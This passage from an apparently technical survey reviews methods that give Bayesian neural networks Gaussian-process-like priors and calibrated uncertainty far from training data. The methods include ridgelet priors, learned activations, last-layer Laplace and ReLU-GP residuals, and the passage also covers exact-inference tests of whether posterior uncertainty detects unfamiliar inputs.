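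$$\frac1{\sigma_u}+\frac{\sigma_u^d(\sigma_u+1)}{\sigma_c}+\frac{\sigma_c\,\sigma_u^d(\sigma_u+1)}{D^{1/d}}+\frac{\sigma_c\,\sigma_u^d\big(\sigma_u+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt N},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the hidden units. Larger hidden weights shrink the first term but inflate the others, which then require larger biases, a finer grid and more units. Halving all four terms takes about 4,000 times as many hidden units even with a single input variable. The bound is pessimistic, however. With 3,000 units, functions sampled on an interval of length 10 were almost indistinguishable from draws of an RBF GP.

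The construction is likely to make the prior overconfident outside the cube. The grid ends at the cube's edge, and a smooth cut-off multiplies the target function by zero beyond it, so the formula reconstructs a function that is zero outside the cube. As the approximation improves, the prior's samples there should all approach zero, leaving the prior with almost no uncertainty in a region where the modeller meant to express ignorance. Very far out, every hidden unit of a finite tanh network saturates, and each sample instead levels off at a constant. The theorem does not cover either case.

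A larger cube helps only if the modeller knows roughly where unfamiliar inputs will lie, and its grid quickly gets too many points to compute with. With eight input variables, a grid of ten points per side has 100 million points.

Matsubara and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. In one, a network with 500 hidden units learned from 43 months of carbon dioxide readings at Mauna Loa and forecast the next 23 months. The target GP encoded a yearly cycle and a rising trend. They conclude that the ridgelet prior can outperform independent weights on regression problems when a suitable GP is available.

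### Learning the activation function

In a wide network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights, the modeller can tune only four variances, and the activation function determines the rest of the kernel. With ReLU and one input variable, the prior variance of the output at $x$ is

$$\sigma_b^2+\tfrac12\sigma_v^2\big(\sigma_u^2x^2+\sigma_c^2\big),$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the total variance of the output weights and $\sigma_b^2$ that of the output bias. It grows with the square of $x$ unless $\sigma_u$ or $\sigma_v$ is zero, and then every sampled function is constant. An RBF kernel has the same variance at every input, so a ReLU network of this kind cannot match it over a wide range, however well a program tunes the variances.

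In *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) give the activation its own adjustable parameters and tune them together with the variances. They tried Padé activations, which are ratios of two polynomials, and piecewise linear activations with adjustable slopes. Both can take shapes that bring the resulting kernel closer to the target. A third option, which became their default, is a network of five units that maps one number to another.

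The matching is simpler than in the method of Tran and colleagues. A wide network's outputs are nearly Gaussian, so the program estimates their mean and covariance from 512 or 1,024 sampled functions and uses the exact formula for the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians. It needs no second network to represent $c$. For a Matérn-5/2 target with 1 or 16 input variables, learning the activation alone fit poorly, but learning it together with the variances fit significantly better than tuning the variances alone. Some runs got stuck in bad solutions, which can be identified by their high final loss.

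On the one-dimensional task with an RBF target, the Wasserstein distance from the GP prior was 6.86 with a learned activation. It was between 7.52 and 8.14 for the three families of Tran and colleagues in networks with three hidden layers. These estimates are above zero even for two sets of draws from the same GP, so they rank the methods but don't measure how much mismatch remains.

It is less clear that the closer prior gives better predictions. On the same task, the learned activation had a lower RMSE than the other priors (0.205 against about 0.25) but a worse NLPD (0.304 against 0.246 to 0.261), so its error bars must have been less accurate. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, the shorter paper on this work, reports that the learned activation's posterior was 10.76 from the exact GP posterior, against 5.61 to 6.81 for the older priors, although it describes the new posteriors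 as equal or better. The learned activation looks better in the longer paper's plots of the gap and of the regions beyond the data, and neither paper explains the conflict.

A network with a well-chosen fixed activation can also imitate the Gaussian process. With tuned Gaussian weights and one hidden layer of 50 units, a bump-shaped activation had an RMSE of 0.25 and an NLPD of 0.24 on this task, while ReLU had 1.16 and 4.10. The main benefit of learning the activation is that the modeller doesn't have to find a suitable one for each kernel. It also makes a shallow network competitive with deeper ones. On five UCI data sets, a single layer of 128 units had a slightly better NLPD than Tran and colleagues' deeper networks on two and a slightly worse one on three.

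### Periodic activations and larger data sets

The tuned prior matches the GP only over the inputs where training enforced the match. Sendera and colleagues tuned a prior on inputs between −3 and 3 and found that functions generated with the default activation drifted away from the GP outside that range. They warn that a network can become either overconfident or too uncertain there. A piecewise linear activation has the same weakness as ReLU, because it continues in a straight line beyond its last segment.

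Their remedy is an activation made of sines and cosines with adjustable frequencies and amplitudes. The simplest case, $\phi(z)=\sin z+\cos z$, shows why this works. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, with $z=u\cdot x+c$ and $z'=u\cdot x'+c$,

$$\phi(z)\,\phi(z')=\cos(z-z')+\sin(z+z').$$

The sine averages to zero, because $z+z'$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The bias cancels in $z-z'=u\cdot(x-x')$, and averaging over Gaussian weights gives

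$$\mathbb E[\phi(z)\phi(z')]=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\sigma_u^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\big).$$

This is exactly an RBF kernel with length scale $1/\sigma_u$ over the whole input space. In the plots of Sendera and colleagues, learned periodic activations also still matched a Matérn GP far from the range used for tuning. *Expressive Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) had earlier built such properties into the network's structure.

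Sendera and colleagues also trained a network that outputs the variances and activation parameters for any given length scale. The length scale can then be chosen from the data without matching the prior to the GP again for each value. On the one-dimensional task, this gave a length scale of 1.65, close to the 1.84 obtained with the exact GP.

With about two million household electricity readings, their BNN had an NLPD of −1.493, compared with −1.460 for an approximate GP with 1,024 summary points. A length scale ten times too long worsened the BNN's NLPD to −1.455. Reducing the coefficient of the KL term between posterior and prior weights to 0.4 improved it to −1.511, an improvement they attribute to the weaker influence of a GP prior that may not have suited the data. The prior added little here, as in the flight-delay experiment with all the training data.

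### A Gaussian process prior on the last layer

The matching problem becomes much easier when only the output weights are random. A neural linear model computes features $h(x)$ with an ordinary network and puts a Gaussian $\mathcal N(0,S)$ on the weights $v$ of its last layer. The function $f(x)=v^{\top}h(x)$ is then exactly a GP with kernel $h(x)^{\top}S\,h(x')$. To imitate a chosen GP at a set of measurement points, let $H$ be the matrix whose rows are the features there, let $K$ be the GP's covariance matrix, and set

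$$S=H^{+}K\,(H^{+})^{\top},$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares fit. In effect, this takes every draw from the GP and replaces it with the closest function that the features can produce. No other prior on $v$ has a smaller 2-Wasserstein distance from the GP at these points. If there are at least as many features as points and the rows of $H$ are linearly independent, the match there is perfect. The ridgelet prior has the same form once the hidden units are fixed, with $\Psi$ in place of $H^{+}$.

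With Gaussian noise, the posterior over $v$ has an exact formula, and the main matrix to invert has one row per feature instead of one per training example.

However, a prior that matches the Gaussian process at the measurement points may not match it at other inputs. As with FSP-Laplace, the features rather than the kernel determine the uncertainty there, and no choice of $S$ can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a training input with nearly the same features.

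Training the features also changes $H$, so the prior drifts away from the GP unless $S$ is recomputed. Sendera and colleagues suggest putting their single-layer BNN, with its learned activation, on top of an ordinarily trained network. That would keep a matched prior over functions of the features, but distances between features would still determine which inputs count as unfamiliar.

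## A Gaussian process added to a ReLU network, with variance that keeps growing

As an input moves away from the training data, a ReLU classifier usually becomes more confident, which is the opposite of what a Gaussian function prior is meant to achieve. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that its confidence approaches certainty in almost every direction. The cause is the one behind the failure that Vernekar and colleagues observed: along any ray, the class scores eventually become straight lines. If an input $x$ is far enough out along its ray, at $\alpha x$, the score of class $c$ is $\alpha\,(u_c\cdot x)+b_c$, and the class $k$ with the steepest slope has the softmax probability

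$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq k}\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,(u_k-u_c)\cdot x+b_c-b_k\big)}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, this tends to 1 unless the steepest slopes tie. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a classifier by dividing all its scores by a constant, only delays the effect.

To see how far out this happens, Hein and colleagues multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until the networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images and on the nearby images that the network classified most confidently. This raised the median factor to $3\times10^{15}$ on MNIST and 45 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

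Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so no valid image is infinitely far from the data. But when they projected the enlarged noise images back into this range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

Some other inputs have no such limits. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow, such as the future time for which a prediction is made from a brain scan. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting distribution within a few years beyond the available data.

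The theorem also depends on the architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded. Batch normalisation, which rescales with statistics from the training data, does not guarantee this. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation bounds the expected output everywhere for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Bounded scores can still be overconfident, since with two classes a score lead of 7 is enough for 99.9% confidence.

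### A Gaussian on the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian over the weights keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below 1, however far away the input is. The Gaussian can be on the last layer alone, as in a last-layer Laplace approximation. If it has mean $m$ and covariance $S$, the score has mean $\mu(x)=m^{\top}h(x)$ and variance $s^2(x)=h(x)^{\top}S\,h(x)$, as in the Bayesian version of an NCP, and the probability of the first class is approximately

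$$p\approx\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2(x)/8}}\right),\qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the probit approximation, which replaces the sigmoid with a similar curve whose average under a Gaussian has an exact formula. It does not move the decision boundary, so accuracy does not change.

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and so do the mean and standard deviation of the score, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the mean is $2\alpha$ and the variance is $\alpha^2$, the argument of the sigmoid tends to $2/\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx3.19$, and the confidence settles near 0.96 (0.98 without the approximation). An ordinary network's confidence would approach 1, but 0.96 is still far too high for an input a million times further out than any training point.

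The limit can be much better or much worse than this, depending on how wide the Gaussian is. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. If the data leave little uncertainty in some direction, $\lambda$ is small and the bound is close to 1. A larger prior variance on the weights lowers the confidence far away, but it also lowers it on familiar inputs.

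The experiments used pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, with noise images multiplied by 100 as the unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary networks averaged between 98.8% and 100% confidence. With last-layer Laplace, the average was 67.5% for digits and 50.6% to 53.5% on three other data sets, close to the ideal of 50%.

The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. With the same method, the network for all ten MNIST digits still had an average confidence of 99.9% on the noise. Its AUROC was 0.096, so it was usually more confident about the noise than about real digits. A Laplace approximation over all layers lowered its average confidence on the noise to 55.6%, but took about 24 times as long to make predictions.

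### A kernel built from infinitely many ReLUs

In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attribute the remaining overconfidence to the network's finite number of ReLU features. Their remedy, the ReLU-GP residual, adds a zero-mean GP to the output of a trained BNN. The GP's variance grows with the cube of the distance from the training data, so its standard deviation eventually outgrows the network's score.

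The kernel comes from a simple model with one input variable. Take $K$ features $\max(0,x-c_i)$, each of which is zero up to a kink at $c_i$ and rises with slope 1 after it. Space the kinks evenly between 0 and an upper limit $c_{\max}$, and give every feature an independent Gaussian weight with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2c_{\max}/K$. The covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is then

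$$\frac{\sigma^2c_{\max}}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(0,x-c_i)\,\max(0,x'-c_i).$$

As $K$ grows, the sum becomes an integral. Only kinks below both inputs contribute, so with $\bar x=\min(x,x')$ and both inputs between 0 and $c_{\max}$,

$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\!\int_0^{\bar x}(x-c)(x'-c)\,dc=\sigma^2\left(\frac{\bar x^3}{3}-\frac{\bar x^2(x+x')}{2}+\bar x\,x\,x'\right).$$

This is the cubic spline kernel. It no longer depends on the upper limit, so the kinks can extend to infinity. Setting $x'=x$ gives the variance, $\sigma^2x^3/3$.

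With finitely many features, an input beyond the last kink activates all of them, and each contributes a variance that grows as $x^2$. With kinks all the way to infinity, the number of active features also grows with $x$, so the total variance grows as $x^3$ instead of $x^2$.

An infinite number of features does not by itself make the variance grow faster than quadratically. A ReLU network with ordinary Gaussian weights has infinitely many features in the infinite-width limit, but its variance still grows quadratically because its random weights and biases put most of the kinks near the origin.

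All these features are zero for negative inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues add a mirror-image set that rises to the left, with its own independent weights. The variance of this two-sided version is $\sigma^2|x|^3/3$. For $N$ input variables they average the one-dimensional kernels, which gives

$$k(x,x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i|^3.$$

They chose an average because a product would be zero whenever a single variable was zero, however extreme the others were.

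### Why it needs no further training

The added variance is close to zero near the origin. With one input variable, it is $0.0003\,\sigma^2$ at $x=0.1$ and $333\,\sigma^2$ at $x=10$. If the modeller centres the data on the origin, scales them suitably and keeps $\sigma^2$ small, the extra GP hardly changes predictions on inputs like the training data.

Conditioning the added GP on the training data, as one normally would, takes extra computation and makes almost no difference here. Nearly all the variance far from the data comes from features whose kinks lie beyond the data. These features are zero at every training point, so the data carry no information about their weights. For example, knowing the added function perfectly between 0 and 0.1 would reduce the variance at $x=100$ from $\sigma^2\,100^3/3$ to $\sigma^2\,99.9^3/3$, a reduction of 0.3%.

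The posterior of the added GP is therefore practically its prior, and Kristiadi and colleagues simply add the two variances. Linearisation gives the BNN's scores the covariance $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, and with the GP this becomes

$$J\Sigma J^{\top}+k(x,x)\,I,$$

with the mean unchanged. The identity matrix means that every class score gets its own independent noise of the same size. A program that already predicts by sampling weights only has to add this noise to each sampled set of scores before applying the softmax. Unlike FSP-Laplace, ReLU-GP residual therefore works on a ReLU BNN that somebody else has trained.

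### Uniform confidence in the limit

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any nonzero input $x$ and any number of classes $C$,

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p(\text{class }c\mid\alpha x)=\frac1C\qquad\text{for every class }c.$$

The proof linearises the network in its weights and uses a multi-class version of the probit approximation. The mean scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, while their standard deviations grow as $\alpha^{3/2}$. The ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore falls as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, so the scaled scores all approach zero and the softmax becomes uniform.

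The probit approximation is convenient, but the exact average also tends to $1/C$. Once the independent noise is much larger than the differences between the means, each class is equally likely to have the highest score.

The table continues the two-class example, in which the score has mean $2\alpha$ and variance $\alpha^2$ from the Gaussian over the weights. The last column includes the GP with $\sigma^2=1$, which adds $\alpha^3/3$ to the variance.

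| $\alpha$ | Ordinary network | Gaussian over the weights | With the added GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The confidence converges to the correct limit, but slowly. It first rises to 0.89 at $\alpha\approx2.5$, before the cubic term dominates, and falls to 0.51 only when $\alpha$ reaches about 19,000. A smaller $\sigma^2$ protects predictions near the data but delays the fall further. In this example, the GP's variance exceeds the variance from the weights only beyond $\alpha=3/\sigma^2$, which is 3,000 if $\sigma^2=0.001$.

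In the experiments, the GP lowered the network's confidence on inputs far from the data. For noise images multiplied by 2,000, the average confidence of an all-layer Laplace approximation fell from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. The ideal is 10%, but each prediction averaged only ten samples. If each sample picks one of the ten classes at random, the most frequent class gets an average share of 27.5%, so the network had essentially reached the limit for ten samples.

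Adding the Gaussian process also works in regression, where it widens the error bars. On the wine data, it raised last-layer Laplace's predicted standard deviation from 24 to 1,949 for random points 2,000 times outside the usual range, but only from 0.126 to 0.129 for familiar points. An approximate GP on its own predicted only 0.98 for the distant points, as expected, because its kernel's variance levels off. On standardised data, an error bar of 1,949 is useless as a forecast, but it makes the model's uncertainty clear.

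### From far away to nearby

The theorem concerns inputs very far from the data, but most unfamiliar images have ordinary pixel values, so the added GP has little effect on them when applied to the raw input. Its variance also depends on the distance from the origin, not from the nearest training point, so it would add almost no uncertainty in a gap in the middle of the data, like the one between the two bands of Hafner and colleagues. An unusual combination of ordinary values gets no extra variance either, because the kernel treats each variable separately.

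Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the kernel to the hidden layers. An image can be close to the training data in its pixels and far from them in the network's internal representation. If $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the representation in layer $l$, standardised with the mean and spread of the training data, the added variance becomes

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}k\big(h^{(l)}(x),h^{(l)}(x);\sigma_l^2\big),$$

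where layer 0 is the input and $L$ is the number of layers. The variance still grows cubically far away, so the theorem still holds. Prediction needs one more pass through the network and a few kernel evaluations. An unfamiliar image with familiar features still gets no extra uncertainty.

Each layer has its own variance $\sigma_l^2$, so there are only four or five numbers to tune. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned them on 2,000 held-out images in two ways. The first maximises the log likelihood of the correct labels. It uses only images like the training data and, in their plots, tended to leave the network overconfident outside that data. The second adds a term that rewards uniform predictions on noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of real images, blurring them and rescaling the contrast.

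A newer approach measures distance from the training data directly. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) attaches a one-dimensional GP to each neuron in the first layer of a trained network. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) extends the idea and propagates the uncertainty to the output with formulas instead of samples. The mean of each GP equals the original activation, so the network's point predictions stay the same. The uncertainty grows as a neuron's input moves away from the values stored during a pass over the training data, so in principle it can also rise in gaps between those values.

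### Results on unfamiliar images

The main test compared last-layer Laplace with and without the hidden-layer version of the added GP. The unfamiliar inputs were noise and images from several other data sets. The table gives the average FPR@95 in per cent, where lower is better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
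| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With the GP, tuned on familiar images only | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With the GP, tuned with noise images | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The added GP improved the average in every case, but by widely varying amounts. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the improvement depended on the noise images. On CIFAR-100, 63% of the unfamiliar images were still mistaken for familiar ones after the best tuning.

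The results for each data set are less encouraging than the averages. Most of the gain on MNIST came from uniform noise, where the error rate fell from 99.7% to zero. For pictures of clothing, it fell from 19.1% to zero. For handwritten letters, which look much more like digits, it only fell from 23.3% to 21.7%. (The five sets that Kristiadi and colleagues list for MNIST average 29.8% without the GP and 4.3% with it, which does not exactly match the figures above.)

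CIFAR-100 had a similar pattern. With noise-based tuning, the rate fell from 47.0% to 29.6% for uniform noise and from 58.6% to 38.7% for clothing. It rose slightly for all three sets of photographs: from 77.4% to 79.7% for house numbers, from 73.5% to 75.7% for rooms, and from 77.9% to 79.1% for CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the rate for photographs fell, but by only 1.5 to 4.1 points. The GP helps mainly with images that are very unlike photographs. Two of the test sets where it did best either resemble the tuning noise or consist of simple grey pictures.

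Noise-based tuning also makes predictions on familiar images too cautious. On CIFAR-10 test images, average confidence fell from 93.4% to 85.9%, although accuracy stayed at 94.3%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, rose from 2.8% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.7% to 15.8% on CIFAR-100. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the calibration as slightly worse, which understates these changes. Tuning on familiar images alone raised the error much less, to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 5.7% on CIFAR-100.

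They attribute the trade-off to the small number of adjustable variances. A single $\sigma_l^2$ per layer cannot make the variance high on unfamiliar images and low on training images that lie close to them. Tuning with small ImageNet photographs instead of noise made the trade-off worse. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error reached 20.3% and FPR@95 rose to 39.5%, so the network was worse at recognising unfamiliar images than without the GP. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, the photographs improved detection slightly, lowering FPR@95 to 7.3% and 61.0%.

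The GP made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with blur, noise and other distortions. The negative log likelihood was 0.872 without the GP and 0.869 with the GP and noise-based tuning. The GP helped more on rotated digits.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues, who include Kristiadi, write that nearby unfamiliar inputs were "more of an afterthought" in ReLU-GP residual. Their own method is not Bayesian. It adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, with the score

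$$z_{\text{extra}}(x)=\sum_j a_j\,h_j(x)^2+b,\qquad a_j>0.$$

The ordinary scores are linear in the features, so the squares exceed them when the features become large. Rashid and colleagues prove that a ReLU network assigns almost any input to the extra class if the input is far enough away. Vernekar and colleagues could not prove this guarantee for an ordinary reject class. Users can treat the extra class as a warning, although the network's prediction far away is not uniform over the original classes.

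On noise multiplied by 10,000, this method had an FPR@95 of zero for every data set. With an extra class but without the squares, the rate was 20% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on SVHN, and the results varied widely between runs.

For realistic unfamiliar images, the squares made hardly any difference. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class with and without the squares, using 300,000 miscellaneous images. On CIFAR-10, FPR@95 was 6.0% with the squares, 5.7% without them and 51.1% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it was 25.9%, 27.5% and 77.2%, respectively. The improvement over the ordinary network on these images therefore came from the extra class and its training images, not from the guarantee about distant inputs.

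## A test with exact inference: does uncertainty mark unfamiliar inputs?

When one of these methods misses an unfamiliar image, the fault could lie in the prior or in the approximation to the posterior. D'Angelo and Henning separated these two causes by avoiding crude approximations. An infinitely wide BNN is a GP, so its posterior for regression has an exact formula. For finite networks they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which comes close to the true posterior on small problems. They checked whether the posterior is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) first made the argument for low-dimensional problems. A 2022 revision added experiments on images and described a conflict between detection and prediction.

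The test measures uncertainty by how much the plausible functions disagree at an input, rather than by the entropy of the prediction, which is also high for familiar but ambiguous inputs.

### Two hypotheses and no uncertainty

Suppose a model contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$ on a bounded interval. A few precise observations rule out $h$. The posterior then puts all its probability on $g$, so the uncertainty is zero both inside and outside the interval. Even though the inference is exact, the uncertainty does not mark inputs outside the interval as unfamiliar.

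A posterior is uncertain away from the data only if the prior gives enough probability to functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. A neural network can represent many such functions, but its architecture and weight prior determine how probable they are.

This matters for evaluation because researchers most commonly use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty (*probly*, 2026). D'Angelo and Henning object that a good detection score does not indicate how well a method approximates the posterior unless researchers know how the exact posterior would score.

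### Why the RBF kernel works in low dimensions

The exact GP with an RBF kernel does behave as hoped, and its variance formula shows why. Splitting the term for the information gained into one part per training point gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)]=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),\qquad \beta(x_*)=(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The first term is the prior variance, which is the same at every input. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates a distribution from samples by placing a small Gaussian bump on each sample and adding the bumps up. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the epistemic uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, so it is high except near training data.

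The analogy is loose. In a density estimate every sample has the same positive weight, whereas the weights $\beta_i$ depend on $x_*$. D'Angelo and Henning state that they are never negative, but this is not true in general. With noiseless training points at 0 and 1 and a length scale of 1, the point at 0 has a weight of about −0.37 in the prediction at 2. (The sum as a whole cannot be negative.)

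The variance is also a poor measure of how dense the data are. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, a single observation removes 98% of the variance at its own location, and a hundred observations there remove 99.98%. The variance shows whether data are nearby, which is usually enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it would hardly distinguish a rare kind of training input from a common one.

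### Why the argument fails for ReLU networks

The main test used 20 training points from two round clusters in the plane, centred at $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. The uncertainty reflected where the clusters were with an RBF kernel, but not with the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, even though that network solved the regression task well.

D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the density argument does not apply. The prior variance of a ReLU network is not constant. With one hidden layer, two input variables and weight and bias variances of 1, it is

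$$k(x,x)=1+\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2\right),$$

which is 1.5 at the origin and 3.5 at the cluster centres. The empty region between the clusters therefore starts out with less uncertainty than the places where the data lie.

The other reason is that the covariance does not fall with distance. For the same network, the covariance between the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(10,0)$ is about 4.2, while the variance at $(1,0)$ is only 1.75. An observation can therefore be very informative about the function far from it.

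Suppose there is one observation at each of the two cluster centres, with a noise variance of 0.02. Under this ReLU kernel, they remove 76% of the prior variance at the origin, the midpoint of the gap between them. Under an RBF kernel with length scale 1, they remove less than 0.1%.

A second data set had 50 points on two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain inside the inner ring and between the rings, but the ReLU networks were not. Their variance does grow far from the origin, so they are worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs that fall in gaps in the training data.

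D'Angelo and Henning ran five HMC chains of 5,000 steps each on finite networks, and the uncertainty already resembled that of the infinite-width GP at moderate widths. Approximation error therefore cannot be the main explanation for the failure in these tests. They also treated the two clusters as a classification problem and saw the same pattern, though the variance formula doesn't hold for classification.

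### Networks that behave like an RBF kernel

A different activation function can restore the desired behaviour. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of cosine units and $d$ input variables has the kernel

$$k(x,x')=\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\Big(e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}+e^{-2\sigma_b^2}\,e^{-\lVert x+x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}\Big)+\sigma_b^2,\qquad \ell=\sqrt d/\sigma_w.$$

The first term in the brackets is an RBF kernel with length scale $\ell$. For the prior variance, where $x'=x$, the second is small except near the origin. With both variances equal to 1, the prior variance is 1.57 at the origin and 1.50 far away, so it is nearly constant. On the two clusters, the uncertainty of this network looked the same as that of the RBF kernel. (The sum of sine and cosine that Sendera and colleagues use removes the second term altogether.)

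An RBF network, whose hidden units are Gaussian bumps with random centres, also works near the data. Among the networks tested on the rings, only this one was uncertain both in the middle and between the rings. But the random centres cluster around the origin, so hardly any bumps lie far out, and the prior variance there shrinks to that of the output bias. This makes the network confident about the most distant inputs. Spreading the centres more widely means the overconfidence starts farther from the origin.

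The architecture of these networks gives them the desired prior over all or much of the input space. Most methods that put a function prior on an existing architecture enforce it only in a region the modeller chooses. D'Angelo and Henning show this limitation with the ridgelet prior on a tanh network of 3,000 units. The network's samples resembled those of the target GP inside the chosen region but not outside it.

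They compare choosing such a region to training on OOD data, because both require guessing in advance where the unfamiliar inputs will be. They do not consider this a flaw in function priors themselves, because they do not think Bayesian inference is inherently connected to OOD detection. But it makes these priors a weaker safeguard, since a safeguard is most needed for inputs that nobody anticipated.

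### Digits and clothing

To test exact inference on images, D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). For each pair, they trained a GP on 1,000 images, with the labels −1 and 1 as regression targets. The unfamiliar inputs were the other eight digits or images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives averages over the five pairs for networks with one hidden layer and for RBF kernels, ordered by length scale. The length scales of the cosine networks follow from the formula above with $d=784$ pixels.

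| Prior | Length scale | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine network | 2.8 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| RBF kernel | 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Cosine network | 8.9 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| RBF kernel | 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network | 28 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU network | – | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

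The RBF kernel's advantage in two dimensions did not carry over to images. The ReLU network, whose uncertainty looked unsuitable there, had a higher AUROC on clothing than any of the RBF-like priors and did about as well on other digits. Scores for other digits varied between pairs by about 0.06, so most differences in that column mean little.

D'Angelo and Henning also compared the extreme cases. For the ReLU network, the most uncertain familiar test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain clothing image. Such reversals are rare, since an AUROC of 0.995 means that a random clothing image gets less uncertainty than a random familiar digit in only about 1 of 200 comparisons. They still rule out any guarantee for individual images.

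They also searched two-dimensional slices of the image space for the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, and these barely looked like digits. Ordinary benchmarks would miss such images, because no collection of test sets can cover everything unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suggest sampling inputs where a model's uncertainty is low and checking whether they resemble the training data. Neither the ReLU network nor the RBF kernel would pass this test in 784 dimensions.

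The RBF kernel fails because it measures distance pixel by pixel. D'Angelo and Henning found that some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some familiar test digits were, so no length scale can sort them all correctly. A short length scale makes some familiar digits count as unfamiliar, and a long one makes some unfamiliar images count as familiar. Density estimates also get worse quickly as dimensions are added, because a realistic number of samples leaves almost all of the space empty. A distance based on what the images show might solve this, but someone would have to supply it.

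### Better predictions or better detection

The study's last test involves a conflict that better inference or a better metric would not remove. The data were 35 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5, about two full periods. The test used two GPs, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel, under which every function repeats exactly.

| Kernel | Squared error on test data | Log evidence |
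|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.029 | −27.6 |
| Periodic | 0.014 | −23.5 |

The log evidence is $\log p(\mathcal D)$, the log probability of the training data under the prior, and modellers often use it to choose between priors. The difference of 4.1 means that the data are nearly 60 times as probable under the periodic prior. The errors varied a good deal between runs (by 0.016 and 0.008), so the evidence is the more reliable of the two results. But the periodic GP's uncertainty stays low along the whole input axis, so it doesn't indicate where the training data were.

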